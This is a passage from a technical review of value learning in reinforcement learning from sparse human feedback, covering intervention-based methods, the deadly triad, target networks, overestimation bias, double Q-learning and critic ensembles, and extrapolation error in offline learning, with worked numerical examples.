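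In a corridor, the delivery robot avoided a walking person in 90% of trials, compared with 45% for a robot trained only by imitation. The four-legged robot had to follow a person who turned sharply, which nobody had done during training. It succeeded in all 20 trials, while the imitation-trained robot failed every time. These tests don't isolate the effect of the TD loss, since the imitation-trained robots also lacked live corrections during training.

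*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) uses bootstrapping to predict human interventions. A high value from its critic means that a person would probably intervene, and a TD loss spreads these predictions to states where nobody has intervened.

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) dropped the value function. When a person overrules an action, their system predicts where the car would have gone if it had repeated that action. It then copies the correction to the first few predicted states and trains the policy to prefer the person's action in those states. Cai and colleagues call this bootstrapping, although it uses no value estimates.

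The method therefore spreads the correction forwards, into trouble that the takeover prevented, whereas TD spreads value backwards to earlier steps. It also spreads disapproval, because every copy includes the overruled action as the worse choice. With real people in MetaDrive, the method reached a success rate of 0.76 after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.46 for PVP. In driving tests, copying to four predicted states worked best. Copying to states further ahead lowered success, because the person's action at takeover was less likely to suit a state many steps later.

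### Values that trigger the takeover

In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a value function to do much of the supervisor's job. They train it offline on recordings of successful and failed attempts. Part of the training uses bootstrapping, through a TD loss with a reward of 1 for success. Another part labels each step of a successful attempt with the fraction of the attempt completed, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end.

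These targets conflict. In a successful attempt of 101 steps at γ = 0.99, the TD loss pulls the first state's value towards 0.37, while the progress label pulls it towards 0. The result is a compromise between expected success and elapsed time, which is still useful for detecting a robot that has stopped making progress. The trigger is based on a risk score:

R = (1 − V) Σ 0.9ⁱ(0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

The sum covers the last eight steps, and ΔVᵢ is the change in value *i* steps ago. The score rises when the value repeatedly gains less than 0.005 per step, and the first factor reduces it near the end of the task. A network learns to predict this score. When the prediction is high enough, the system takes control and steers towards a similar high-value state from an earlier attempt. People in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues similarly stepped in when progress stalled.

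On five tasks with a real robot arm, people controlled 14.6% of the training steps under the new method, compared with 34.3% under the method it builds on. Success rose by seven episodes in a hundred, from 81% to 88%, so the reduction in human work is the clearer result.

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated value function may trigger recovery too early or too late. A person can still take over, but the automatic trigger responds only to stalled progress. If the robot moves quickly towards success in a way the person would have stopped, the estimated value keeps rising and the trigger stays off.

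## The deadly triad: when updates push values to infinity

Training that combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, known as the deadly triad, may not settle on any set of values. The methods described so far assume that it does settle, even if the values aren't the ones people meant. Sutton and Barto's textbook gives an example of training that fails to settle with only two states and one weight.

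### Two states and one weight

The first state leads to the second, which leads to the end of the episode. Every reward is zero, as if a person had judged both steps neutral. Each state has a single feature, which is 1 for the first state and 2 for the second, so one weight *w* gives them values of *w* and 2*w*. Both values are correct when *w* = 0.

With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1, a TD update at the first state gives

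w ← w + 0.1 × (0.9 × 2w − w) = 1.08w

The target, 1.8*w*, is higher than the current value, so the update raises *w*. That also raises the value of the second state, and therefore the next target. If training repeats this one update 100 times, *w* goes from 1 to about 2,200, although every judgment was neutral. Repeating the update makes *w* keep growing at any γ above 0.5.

An update at the second state has a target of 0, because the episode ends there:

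w ← w + 0.1 × (0 − 2w) × 2 = 0.6w

The last factor, 2, is the gradient. If training makes six first-state updates for each second-state update, each round multiplies *w* by 0.95 and the values shrink to zero. With seven, each round multiplies *w* by 1.03 and the values grow forever.

Removing any one ingredient stops the growth. In a table, the second state's value doesn't change, while the first state's value moves to 0.9 times that number and stops. This is why, as *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* explains, the stability of off-policy updates in a table doesn't depend on state frequencies. Without bootstrapping, the target for the first state is the observed return of 0, and each update multiplies *w* by 0.9. With on-policy data, every visit to the first state leads to a visit to the second, and the two updates together multiply *w* by 0.65.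 Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015) explain in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* that a system that enters the highly valued state also has to leave it.

The rule that any two ingredients are safe holds for linear models. A nonlinear model can diverge even on-policy, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1997, but it often doesn't. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that successfully combined bootstrapping with function approximation on data from its own current play.

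### Two classic counterexamples

In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's version of the two-state example, the second state leads back to itself instead of to the end. At γ = 0.99, its target, γ × 2*w*, is only slightly below its current value, so an update there multiplies *w* by 0.996, while an update at the first state multiplies it by 1.098. It takes 24 updates of the second state to offset one of the first. A system that follows the policy would make them, since it never leaves the second state, but training that updates both states equally often diverges. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) uses the same two states and calls the correct answer, zero, a "repelling equilibrium" because the weight moves away from zero unless it starts exactly there.

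Baird's counterexample, from 1995, is older and larger. The original had six states arranged in a star. *sutton chap11* (2019) summarizes the textbook version, which has seven states, zero rewards and γ = 0.99. The policy that produces the data moves to one of the six outer states, chosen at random, with probability 6/7 and to the seventh state with probability 1/7, so it visits all seven equally often. The policy under evaluation always moves to the seventh. Eight weights give outer state *i* the value 2wᵢ + w₈ and the seventh state the value w₇ + 2w₈, so the features can represent the correct values exactly.

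Suppose the outer states have values of 3 and the seventh state has a value of 12. Every target is 0.99 × 12, or 11.88, so the TD error is 8.88 at each outer state and −0.12 at the seventh. One update at each state raises the shared weight w₈ six times, by 8.88 times the learning rate each time, and lowers it once, by 0.24 times the learning rate, because the seventh state's value counts w₈ twice. The net increase in w₈ raises the seventh state's value, and with it the next targets. Under the policy being evaluated, the system would stay in the seventh state and the six increases would never happen. The values diverge even when every update uses exact averages, so sampling noise is not the cause.

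### Why TD has no objective to descend

Most neural networks learn by reducing a fixed measure of error, and a small enough gradient step always reduces it. A TD update may not reduce the TD error, however small the step. In the two-state example with *w* = 1, the first state's TD error is 0.8 before an update and 0.864 after it. The update would have reduced the error if the target had stayed still, but the target moved further than the value did. Researchers call this a semi-gradient update because it includes the weights' effect on V(s) but not their effect on V(s′).

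*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that TD updates aren't the gradient of any objective. A table with two entries shows why. If the updates were the gradient of some function, V(s₂) would have to influence the update to V(s₁) exactly as much as V(s₁) influences the update to V(s₂), because the order of differentiation doesn't matter. But when s₁ leads to s₂ and not the reverse, the first influence is γ and the second is zero. TD still converges in a table despite having no objective, but something else has to guarantee that convergence. With shared weights, the guarantee often depends on how frequently training updates each state.

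### Soft divergence in Atari games

By 2018 there was an obvious puzzle. DQN used all three ingredients and had learned to play many Atari games. Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, tested 336 variants of it on 57 games, with three runs of each, or more than 57,000 runs in all. They varied four things:

- the number of observed rewards before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10)
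- the size of the network (four sizes)
- how strongly training favoured steps with large TD errors, a technique called prioritized replay (four strengths, with and without a correction for the uneven sampling)
- how the target chose and evaluated the next action (four ways)

They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100, in magnitude. They called any estimate outside the range from −100 to 100 soft divergence. It was common, and values often climbed past a million. But no run produced the numerical overflow that would indicate unlimited growth, and most of the inflated values later fell back below 100.

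A small change to the two-state example reproduces this recovery. Van Hasselt and colleagues added a second learnable number, *u*, so that the values became *w*(1 + *u*) and *w*(2 + *u*). Training could then change the features as well as the weight, as it can in a deep network. With both states updated equally often, the values first rose sharply and then returned to zero.

The choice of target made a large difference. Plain Q-learning, which uses the live network throughout, diverged softly in 61% of runs. When a separate copy chose the next action but the live network still evaluated it, the share was 33%. The two versions in which the copy did the evaluating were the most stable. One was the ordinary target network, and the other was double Q-learning, in which the live network chooses the action and the copy evaluates it. The other three factors had these effects:

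| Change | Soft divergence, plain Q-learning | Soft divergence, double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 observed reward to 10 | Fell from 94% to 21% | Also fell |
| From small to larger networks | Rose from 53% to 67% | Stayed at about 10% |
| From uniform replay to strong prioritization | Rose from 52% to 77% | Rose from 2% to 23% |

Larger networks produced unrealistic values more often than smaller ones, contrary to the paper's prediction that they would behave more like tables and so diverge less. The larger networks still played better.

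Runs with soft divergence generally played worse, but some plain Q-learning runs with values around 1,000 still scored reasonably well, presumably because the actions were still ranked correctly. The best single configuration used plain Q-learning, uniform replay, a large network and ten observed rewards. Using ten observed rewards reduced the amount of bootstrapping, which apparently provided most of the benefit of a target network.

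These rates describe the DQN family of 2018, trained for about 20 million frames per run, and current systems use different networks and more safeguards. The rates still show that each ingredient of the triad can be stronger or weaker, and that value estimates can go wrong without growing to infinity.

### What target networks can and can't do

Suppose an engineer adds a target network to the two-state example with only first-state updates, and refreshes it every 100 updates. Over the first 100 updates, *w* rises from 1 to almost 1.8, its fixed target, whereas without the target network it would reach 2,200. Each refresh then multiplies the target by about 1.8, so *w* keeps growing and is about 357 after 1,000 updates. Van Hasselt and colleagues likewise found that a target network slowed the divergence in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's example but did not prevent it.

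*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives a condition under which the delay helps. It compares refreshing the target after every update with fitting the model completely to each frozen target before refreshing. If complete fitting is stable however the preferred actions change along the way, learning also converges to the same solution with any sufficiently long refresh period. Under the same condition, learning converges with a target network that follows the live one as a moving average, provided it moves slowly enough. The condition fails in the two-state example with only first-state updates, where complete fitting multiplies *w* by 1.8 each time.

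Longer delays between target updates can also cause divergence. Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025), in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that ordinary TD can converge where complete fitting diverges, and vice versa. Suppose the second state's feature in the example is −2, so its value is −2*w*. With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary update at the first state multiplies *w* by 0.72, which is stable. Fitting the first state completely to a frozen target multiplies *w* by −1.8, so the weight flips sign and grows. At the same learning rate, 11 updates per target converge and 12 diverge. Wu and colleagues warn that more updates per target can be destabilizing when the features are poor, which is plausible when few labels are available to shape them.

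The delay also slows learning. In experiments in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026), training with short refresh periods sometimes failed entirely, training with medium ones was fast at first but then stalled, and training with long ones was slow but succeeded. The paper proves that lengthening the period during training improves efficiency, but the proof covers only values stored in a table. For neural networks with delayed targets, *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (2026) describes convergence guarantees as scarce.

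### Gradient and emphatic TD

Baird proposed giving TD an objective to minimize. His residual-gradient method is a form of Bellman residual minimization, so it accounts for how changing the weights also changes the target. In the two-state example, an update at the first state then multiplies *w* by 0.936 instead of 1.08. But *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) notes that the method can be slow. If outcomes are random, it also needs two independent samples of what follows the same state, which usually requires a simulator. And a small Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate values, as the experiments with the simulated cheetah showed.

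Gradient TD methods avoid the need for a second sample by learning a second function, h(s), that predicts the TD error at each state. The version called TDC, for TD with gradient correction, changes the weights as follows:

w ← w + α[δ∇V(s) − γh(s)∇V(s′)]

Here δ is the TD error. The first term is the ordinary TD update, and the second subtracts the update's expected effect on the target. In the example, once *h* has learned the error of 0.8*w*, the two terms are 0.8*w* and 1.44*w*, and *w* shrinks by the same factor of 0.936. Until then, the correction is too weak and *w* can still grow. In the linear case, TDC converges to the same solution as TD. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TDC as nearly as fast as ordinary TD and extends the convergence proof to off-policy learning with eligibility traces.

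For years almost nobody used these methods with deep networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025) changed the critic of PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, to a form of TDC that also pulls *h* towards zero. Over 30 runs on each of four simulated robots, the new version clearly beat ordinary PPO on two and matched it on the other two, with no loss of speed. They tuned their own method's settings but used standard settings for PPO, so some of the gain may come from tuning. A related method that learns from each step once, without storing it, beat two competitors on all five small Atari-like games they tried.

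The correction alone wasn't enough. When Elelimy and colleagues removed the pull on *h*, performance fell, most of all in the PPO version. They leave open whether their versions converge with nonlinear networks. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) analyzes TDC with a two-layer network. But most deep reinforcement learning algorithms still use semi-gradient updates, according to *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

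Emphatic TD leaves the form of the update alone and changes how much each one counts. Sutton and colleagues weight a state by how often the data visit it, plus the discounted visits that the policy under evaluation would go on to make from the other states in the data:

f(s′) = d(s′) + γ Σ f(s)P(s,s′)

Here d is the share of updates at each state, P is the probability of moving from *s* to *s′* under the policy being evaluated, and the sum runs over all states *s*. In the diverging case, with seven first-state updates for each second-state update, the shares are 0.875 and 0.125, and the weights are 0.875 and 0.9125. The single update at the second state therefore counts 7.3 times as much as each update at the first. An update this large would overshoot at a learning rate of 0.1, but at 0.01 a full round multiplies *w* by about 0.75.

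Sutton and colleagues prove that this weighting makes linear TD stable for off-policy data in general, with only one set of weights and one learning rate to set. But in the example, a rare update counts 7.3 times as much as a common one, and so does any noise in the rewards or outcomes at that state. The lower learning rate also slows all learning. No weighting can help if the data never include the second state.

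### Normalization and fresh data

Gallici and colleagues stabilized Q-learning by adding layer normalization to the network. This rescales a layer's outputs so that the resulting list of features has a length of at most 1, however large the inputs or weights are. In the two-state example, dividing each feature by its own size would turn both into 1, and an update at the first state would multiply *w* by 0.99. The two states would then share one value, but a network with many features can still distinguish states by the pattern of their features.

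The proof builds on a condition that covers both off-policy data and nonlinearity. Suppose a small change in the last layer's weights moves V(s) by *a* and V(s′) by *b*. Off-policy instability requires γab to exceed a² on average, as in the example, where *a* is 1, *b* is 2 and γab is 1.8. Normalization limits *b* to 1 for a weight change of size 1, so γab − a² is at most γ²/4, or about 0.2 at γ = 0.9, whichever policy produced the data. A penalty that pulls the last layer's weights towards zero at a slightly higher rate than this removes the remaining off-policy instability. Instability from nonlinearity fades as the network gets wider, so a sufficiently wide network converges without a target network or replay buffer.

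But the penalty distorts values. If a state has a feature of length 1 and a fixed human label of 1, the theoretical minimum penalty at γ = 0.9 lowers its value to about 0.83. Gallici and colleagues advise using the penalty sparingly. In their experiments, only Baird's counterexample needed it, and even there normalization did more than the penalty to prevent divergence.

Their algorithm, PQN, has no target network and no large store of old experience. It plays many copies of a game at once and trains on what has just happened. On ten Atari games, it outscored PPO and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. On all 57 games, it eventually matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complicated descendant of DQN, in up to 50 times less computing time. Removing the normalization hurt performance significantly, as did relying on one-step targets. The best λ was 0.65. PQN therefore combines normalized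 features, less bootstrapping and data close to the current policy, so its success is good evidence that Q-learning no longer needs a target network but weaker evidence that normalization alone is enough. The guarantee also covers only convergence, and Gallici and colleagues note that the solution can still have a value error.

The most direct way to address the problem is to use only on-policy data. But every change in the policy makes older experience off-policy, so when people supply the labels, the system has to discard judgments they spent time making. An engineer can instead reweight old data to match what the current policy would visit, but Sutton and colleagues report that an early method of this kind had such high variance that researchers gave it up.

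### What this means for sparse labels

Neutral judgments make the two-state example easy to follow, but the more worrying case is one in which training converges. Suppose the person gives the last step a label of 1 and the first step is still worth 0. The correct values are 0.9 and 1. One weight can't produce both, but *w* = 0.58 comes fairly close, with values of 0.58 and 1.16. At a learning rate of 0.1, the second state's value, measured just after its own update, settles as follows:

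| First-state updates per second-state update | Value of the second state |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 3.38 |
| 6 | 8.36 |
| 7 | Grows without limit |

The label is the same in every row, and training uses it in every round. With six updates per round nothing diverges, but the state the person scored 1 has a value above 8. Updating the second state more often would help. Asking the person to confirm that the first step deserves 0 would not, because training already treats it as 0. When labels are sparse, choosing which states to update can therefore matter as much as choosing which to judge.

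Whether the feedback continues also depends on how training uses the label. If the person's judgment were used as a fixed value of 0.9 for the first state, that state's target would no longer contain *w*, and the feedback would stop. If the judgment were used as a reward, the target would still contain γV(s′), unless the episode ended there.

Hoppe and Toussaint (2020), in *QGraph-bounded Q-learning*, use the term "anchors" for states that need no bootstrapping, and they tested what happens without them. They trained a tiny critic ten times on every possible selection from four recorded steps and compared its values across the repeats. The values were almost perfect for steps that led straight to the end of the task, and nearly as consistent for steps connected to the end through other recorded steps. They varied much more for runs that broke off before the end, and most of all for loops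 with no recorded way out, where the critic failed to find the correct value reliably even though it was well defined.

The experiment is very small, but the same structures are common where labels are scarce. A recording that stops when time runs out is a broken-off run, like D to C to B in the earlier example, and its last target depends on a state that training never updates. Replaying such recordings more often because they are plentiful adds first-state updates without the second-state updates that would limit the values' growth. An engineer who wants to use these recordings can increase the sampling rate for steps that reach an ending or a fixed label, and can check whether any value exceeds what the labels and γ allow. That check would catch the 8.36 in the table, since no true value there can exceed 1, but it would miss errors within the possible range.

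## Overestimation: how taking the maximum inflates values

Values can be too high even when training is stable. Q-learning's target uses the highest of several estimates, and when those contain random errors, the highest one tends to be an overestimate. The same problem in auctions is called the winner's curse. The winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 0.1 unless both are too low, which happens one time in four, so its average is 0.05. Bootstrapping puts that 0.05 into the target for the previous state, where taking another maximum adds more overestimation.

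### The size of the bias

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the average excess for *m* equally good actions whose errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε. The probability that one error is at most *x* is

y = (x + ε)/(2ε)

which runs from 0 to 1. The probability that all *m* errors are at most *x* is yᵐ, so the largest *y* has density myᵐ⁻¹ and its average is

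∫₀¹ y × myᵐ⁻¹ dy = m/(m + 1)

Converting back with x = 2εy − ε gives the average excess:

2εm/(m + 1) − ε = ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

With four actions and ε = 0.1, the excess is 0.06. Each backup multiplies it by γ, so if it recurs at every later step, the total is 0.06 × (γ + γ² + …), or about 6 at γ = 0.99. By comparison, a single label of +1 can add at most 1 to any value.

Like biased labels, the excess can reverse the order of states. Suppose each square of the corridor has four equally good ways forward, with the same errors, and γ is 0.99:

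| Square | Correct value | Value with the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The person's label is at the exit, but the square furthest from the exit now has the highest value. Thrun and Schwartz show that this happens when the discount factor γ is above 1/(1 + *c*), where *c* is the excess per step. This limit is 0.943 here. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, they calculate that errors above about 0.009 should cause failure at every discount factor, even if all the later values on the path are right.

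They tested the theory on a simulated robot that earned +1 for reaching a goal and −1 for collisions. At the highest discount factor they tried, 0.98, the robot failed completely even with the best of their function approximators. With one of the weaker networks, the estimated values were often too high by 10 or more, although no correct value could exceed 1.

The bias is largest when all actions are equally good. If the best action's true value is more than 2ε above the others, no error can change which estimate is highest, and the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz expected a large bias in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, and a smaller one in games with few good moves.

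The errors don't have to be independent or uniform for the maximum to be too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if *m* actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates average zero with a mean square of *C*, the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m − 1)) too high. For four actions with errors as large as those in the example, this lower bound is 0.033.

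### Why scarce labels make it worse

Suppose a person has judged one action in a state so often that its estimated value is exactly right, at 1. Three other actions are worth 0.9, but nobody has judged them, and the errors in their estimates are uniform between −0.2 and 0.2. Taking the maximum selects one of the unjudged actions 58% of the time. With ten unjudged actions, this rises to 94%. The person has correctly approved the best action, but that approval does not lower the estimates for the others.

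An experiment by van Hasselt and colleagues shows that overestimation can occur even when the labels contain no noise. In each state, ten actions had the same true value. The researchers fitted a separate curve to each action, using exact values at a few states and leaving out different states for each one. The highest of the ten curves was above the true value in almost every state. More flexible curves passed through every known value but made larger errors in the gaps, which made the overestimation there worse.

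Training down the values of the other actions can protect a judged state from overestimation. The margin loss that Jiang and colleagues used for corrections does this by keeping the value of every alternative below that of the action the labeller chose, but it protects only the states with corrections. Thrun and Schwartz suggested a more general version that adds artificial training points with low values wherever data are sparse.

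A system can also correct an overrated action by trying it (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo et al., 2021, *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*). But when rewards come from people, trying the action helps only if someone judges the result or the action leads to a state with a reliable value.

### When inflation changes the choice

Inflating every action's value equally does not change how the actions rank, and DQN played Atari's Pong perfectly despite slightly overestimating its values. According to *ADDQ* (2025), overestimation misleads a system when it is greater in some places than in others. If the actions on the right are noisier than those on the left, the system may go right for that reason alone.

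The importance of the bias therefore depends on its size relative to the gap in value between actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calculates both for an engine-replacement model, in which the better action's value is 0.231 higher at high mileage. When the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the maximum is 0.00001 too high. At 0.5, it is 0.18 too high, or 79% of the gap. Ten times as much noise produces about 18,000 times as much bias, so a few more labels on close alternatives could remove most of the bias.

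Nearly uniform inflation can still lead to the wrong choice when one option's value is not inflated. In van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010), a simulated roulette player could make any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about 5 cents on average, or walk away with nothing. After 100,000 updates of every action at γ = 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Walking away was still valued at $0, so Q-learning ranked betting above leaving. A better schedule of learning rates reduced the bets' values to about $9.60, which was still far too high.

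### Double Q-learning and Double DQN

Van Hasselt's remedy uses two value tables, A and B, which learn from separate experiences. When the system updates A, it picks the next action with A but takes that action's value from B:

Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α[r + γQ_B(s′,a\*) − Q_A(s,a)]

Here a\* is the action with the highest value in A. Updates to B swap the roles of A and B. A positive error in A can still determine which action is chosen, but B's error for that action is independent, so it is no more likely to be positive than negative. In roulette, the values approached the correct ones much faster.

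In a small grid world with very noisy rewards, double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning. But after 10,000 steps, its estimate of the starting state's value was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's, so the improvement must have come from ranking actions better.

Double DQN adapts the idea to neural networks. DQN's target is r + γ max Q̂(s′,a′), where Q̂ is the target network. Double DQN selects the action with the live network instead:

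r + γQ̂(s′,a\*), where a\* has the highest Q(s′,a)

The two networks in Double DQN aren't independent, but DQN already has both, so the change doesn't require an extra network. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested. Double DQN brought the estimates much closer to the true values and raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%. It did worse than DQN in some games, including Centipede, where the score fell from 63% to 21%.

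In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores dropped as its value estimates rose sharply. Double DQN was much more stable with the same network and the same use of old data, so Van Hasselt and colleagues concluded that overestimation was the cause. The instability also looks like the deadly triad. The two explanations are compatible, since feedback between values can amplify an upward bias in the targets.

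### The minimum of two critics

When actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, a system can't compare them all. An actor-critic method instead trains a policy to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. This training favors actions that the critic overestimates, so the bias occurs even without an explicit maximum.

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, found that Double DQN's target helped little here, because the policy changes slowly and the live and target networks stay too similar. Their algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate:

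r + γ min[Q̂₁(s′,a′), Q̂₂(s′,a′)]

The action *a′* comes from a slowly updated copy of the policy, plus a little noise. Removing the minimum while keeping the rest of TD3 changed the average returns as follows:

| Simulated robot | TD3 | TD3 without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Cheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

Taking the minimum of the two value estimates was essential for the simulated ant but slightly harmful for the simulated cheetah. Fujimoto and colleagues accepted that it could make values too low, but argued that underestimation does less damage. The policy avoids underrated actions, so those errors don't spread the way overestimates do.

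### Larger ensembles

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, extended the minimum to any number of critics, N. Their target takes the lowest estimate for each action and then the highest of those:

r + γ max min Qᵢ(s′,a′)

They derived the average bias for equally good actions with uniform errors. For the earlier example of four actions and ε = 0.1, their formula gives these values before discounting:

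| Critics | Average bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.060 |
| 2 | +0.019 |
| 3 | −0.007 |
| 4 | −0.024 |
| 10 | −0.063 |

Three critics nearly remove the bias, while ten produce an underestimate as large as the original overestimate. If that underestimate recurred at every step with γ = 0.99, values would end up about 6 too low. The best number of critics depends on how many actions there are and how close their values are, which varies from state to state.

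Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, separated the size of the ensemble from the strength of the correction. Their method, REDQ, trains ten critics but takes the minimum over a random two of them for each update:

r + γ min[Q̂ᵢ(s′,a′), Q̂ⱼ(s′,a′)]

The full target also includes a bonus for varied actions. When values are stored in a table, the average bias after an update provably depends only on how many critics enter the minimum. Adding critics to the ensemble while keeping that number fixed makes the averaged estimate less noisy without making it more pessimistic.

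Chen and colleagues also measured how much the bias varied between states and actions, which they consider just as important as its average. With 20 updates for every step the robot took, an ordinary two-critic method had a fluctuating and very uneven bias. REDQ's values were slightly too low, but by nearly the same amount everywhere. Compared with a leading method that learns a model of its environment, REDQ performed 1.4 times as well halfway through training and 1.1 times as well at the end. When they instead took the minimum over every critic in an ensemble of more than three, the value estimates for the simulated ant became far too low and training became unstable.

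### How a minimum can hide good actions

Taking the minimum lowers an estimate most where the critics disagree, and they tend to disagree about actions that people have rarely judged. Suppose a frequently judged action is worth 0.5 and both critics estimate it correctly. A rarely judged action is worth 0.6, but each critic's error is uniform between −0.4 and 0.4. The lower of the two estimates averages 0.47, so on average the better action looks worse. With ten critics, the lowest estimate averages 0.27.

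The argument that underestimates don't spread is less reassuring here. If the system avoids an underrated action, the person never sees or labels it, so the error can last, whereas an overrated action at least gets tried. Fujimoto and colleagues count the preference for states with more certain values as a benefit because it makes policy updates safer, which is a good reason to keep it where mistakes are harmful. But a system with this preference stays close to what people have already judged, even when they would prefer something else.

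Lan and colleagues showed that overestimation can help or hurt, using a choice between ending the episode with no reward and entering a state with eight actions whose rewards were very noisy. When those rewards averaged 0.1, Q-learning found the right choice fastest, and double Q-learning settled on a worse policy because its values were too low. When they averaged −0.1, every method found the right choice, but double Q-learning was the fastest.

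Double Q-learning can underestimate values even though it doesn't take a minimum. Its target is, on average, the true value of the actions it selects, which is less than the best action's value if it sometimes selects a worse one. For example, if the best action is worth 1 and the algorithm selects an action worth 0.9 in 30% of cases, the average target is 0.97.

Later methods often make the amount of pessimism adjustable:

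mean of the critics − β × their standard deviation

With two critics, β = 1 gives the minimum, β = 0 gives the mean and β = −1 gives the maximum. Some methods adjust β during training, based on either an estimate of the critics' error or which setting earns more reward.

### What controls overestimation now

By 2024, there was good evidence that changing the network could work better than changing the target. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 60 variants of soft actor-critic on 14 simulated robot tasks. Soft actor-critic is a widely used method that normally takes the lower of two critics' value estimates. Layer normalization reduced overestimation more than techniques designed to reduce it. In networks that already had normalization or periodic resets of their weights, adding the minimum or another form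 of pessimism often made performance significantly worse.

Overestimation was still associated with poor performance in these experiments. The best remedy depended on the task. Layer normalization was essential for simulated dogs but performed very poorly on a set of manipulation tasks. Spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, worked better on those tasks.

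Several newer papers focus more on values that are too low. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) replaces the minimum of two critics' estimates with their mean or maximum. This raised the value estimates and often improved performance with small policy networks, and sometimes with normal-sized ones. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) keeps the minimum but penalizes large disagreements between the critics, because these lead to persistent underestimation.

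The original bias also persists. In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025), adding zero-mean noise to a target that takes a maximum raised values above the optimal ones, although learning was faster than with a target that averages over the current policy's actions. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) found that Q-learning's overestimation and double Q-learning's underestimation both grow with the number of actions. New methods such as the one in *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still take the minimum of two critics.

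Overestimation therefore no longer looks like the main obstacle for large, well-normalized critics. Fast early growth in values, which Bu and colleagues linked to failed runs, is still a warning sign, whatever its cause. Much of this evidence comes from robot benchmarks that compute a reward at every step. When human labels are scarce, normalization can keep an unjudged action's estimate from becoming extreme, but in the example with three unjudged actions, an error of just over 0.1 was enough to rank a worse action first.

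## Offline reinforcement learning: values of actions missing from the data

In offline learning, the system can't try actions that are missing from the data, so it can overrate one of them throughout training. Bootstrapping then copies the error into the values of earlier states.

Suppose a log records the work of an assistant that writes reports. Whenever the assistant finished a draft, it sent the draft to a reviewer, and the reviewers' labels give that action a value of 0.7. It never published a draft directly, though it could have. A neural network produces a value for any input, so it also produces one for publishing directly, say 0.9. With γ = 0.9, Q-learning's target for the previous step is γ times the highest value in the next state, or 0.81. If the target used only the recorded action, it would be 0.63.

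The log has no row in which the assistant published directly, so no update corrects the value of that action. The value is used in training only as part of a target, and changes only as a side effect of updates to other values. Each further pass over the log spreads the 0.9 to earlier steps. Because the target takes a maximum, missing actions tend to push values up, as in the previous section.

### Three causes of extrapolation error

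Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called this problem extrapolation error and gave three causes.

- **Absent data:** The log doesn't contain the action, as with publishing directly. The estimate then depends on whatever similar data exist and on how the network extends them, and it can be arbitrarily wrong.
- **Model bias:** The log contains the action but too few of its possible outcomes. If reviewers approve half of all reports of some kind and the log contains two of them, there is a one in four chance that the reviewers approved both. Training then values the action at 1 instead of 0.5.
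- **Training mismatch:** The log contains enough data, but training counts each action as often as it appears there. If the new policy relies on an action that makes up 1% of the log, errors on that action have little effect on the training loss.

More labels on recorded actions reduce model bias, and reweighting the data can reduce training mismatch. Neither helps with absent data, so the engineer has to collect new data or make an assumption about the missing actions.

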